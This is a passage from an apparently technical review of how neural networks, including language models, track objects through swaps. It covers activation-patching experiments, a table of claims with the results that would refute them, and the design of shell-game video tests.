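| 2 | 88 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 75 | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 52 | 17 | 100 | 88 |

(Scores are percentages.)

The model could always report the last swap, and it could usually find an object when given the final arrangement. Its main difficulty was evidently combining several swaps. It even lost track of objects that no swap had moved.

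Dai and Fan then tried to transfer the arrangement between two lists with different first swaps but the same second swap. They copied the activations for the second swap's line from one list to the other. In lists of three to five objects, the model's answers matched the list the activations came from 28 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 13 to 39 percent after a sham edit that wrote back the original activations. The model still reported the first swap correctly every time.

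Dai and Fan take this as evidence that the line's activations carry the arrangement. The activations might instead carry a record of the other list's first swap, which the model uses when asked for a place. The correct reports of the first swap don't rule this out, because the model could get those answers from the first swap's own line, which the edit did not change.

When the model could write out its reasoning, it went back through the list and gave the right place in 38 of 39 edited cases. A model that reasons this way can record the arrangement in the text it writes, so a probe applied only to the original list could miss it.

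### Claims and possible refutations

For a model that reads swaps of three objects, each claim needs its own measurement:

| Claim | Measurement | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the arrangement | Train on full arrangements and score each object on new lists | Each object's place stays at 1/3, although the probe detects a planted signal |
| The model tracks more than parity | Score the model's own answers for each object | Each object's place stays at 1/3 |
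| One activation holds a linear record of every object before the question | Probe that activation after each swap | The probe finds no such record, although it detects a planted one |
| The answer takes its parity from early layers | Restore the original activations beyond those layers in a run with the opposite parity | The answer regains the original parity |
| The model uses codes to link objects to places | Exchange two objects' codes | The answers stay the same |
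| Errors come from combining swaps | Ask about the last swap, and separately give the final arrangement | The model makes as many errors on these questions |

### When the objects are in video

In video, the network must infer the swaps before it can combine them. In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, Fujii and Yamakita (2026) built an intermediate case. They trained sequence models on lists of swaps, and separately on a shell game with five identical cups. In the game, the model receives the cups' coordinates, plus signals showing where the ball starts and when to answer. The coordinates are sorted by position, so a cup's place in the input doesn't identify it. Each swap exchanges neighbouring cups.

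A ball is often still in its starting place after one swap between neighbouring cups, which raises the baseline above chance. With five cups and four equally likely swaps, a ball under an end cup stays put 75 percent of the time, and a ball under any other cup 50 percent. Always guessing the starting place is right 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for a random guess. Fujii and Yamakita therefore compare each model with a baseline that uses only the starting place and the number of swaps.

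Identical objects also have no distinct names for a network to attach codes to. The position codes that Kang and colleagues found in vision-language models are attached to the words for objects, and they describe where an object is rather than which one it is. Steering with these codes reversed the model's preference between "left" and "right" in about 64 percent of cases, compared with 29.5 percent for random vectors of the same size. The effect was weaker than the one Feng and Steinhardt found in text. In video, an identity code would also have to move with the object from patch to patch, whereas a word's activations stay at the same token.

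Three identical cups make a better video test than two, because the parity of the number of swaps no longer gives the answer. If only one cup is marked at the start, the label needs to give only its current place, not the full arrangement. The researcher can also adapt Dai and Fan's question about the last swap by training a second probe to read which two cups have just changed places. This would help to interpret failures like those of the vision-language models that Liu and Lee tested, whose accuracy fell sharply after one swap. If the second probe succeeds but no probe can find the marked cup, the network probably represents the swap but doesn't use it to update the cup's place. If both fail, the network may not detect the swap at all.
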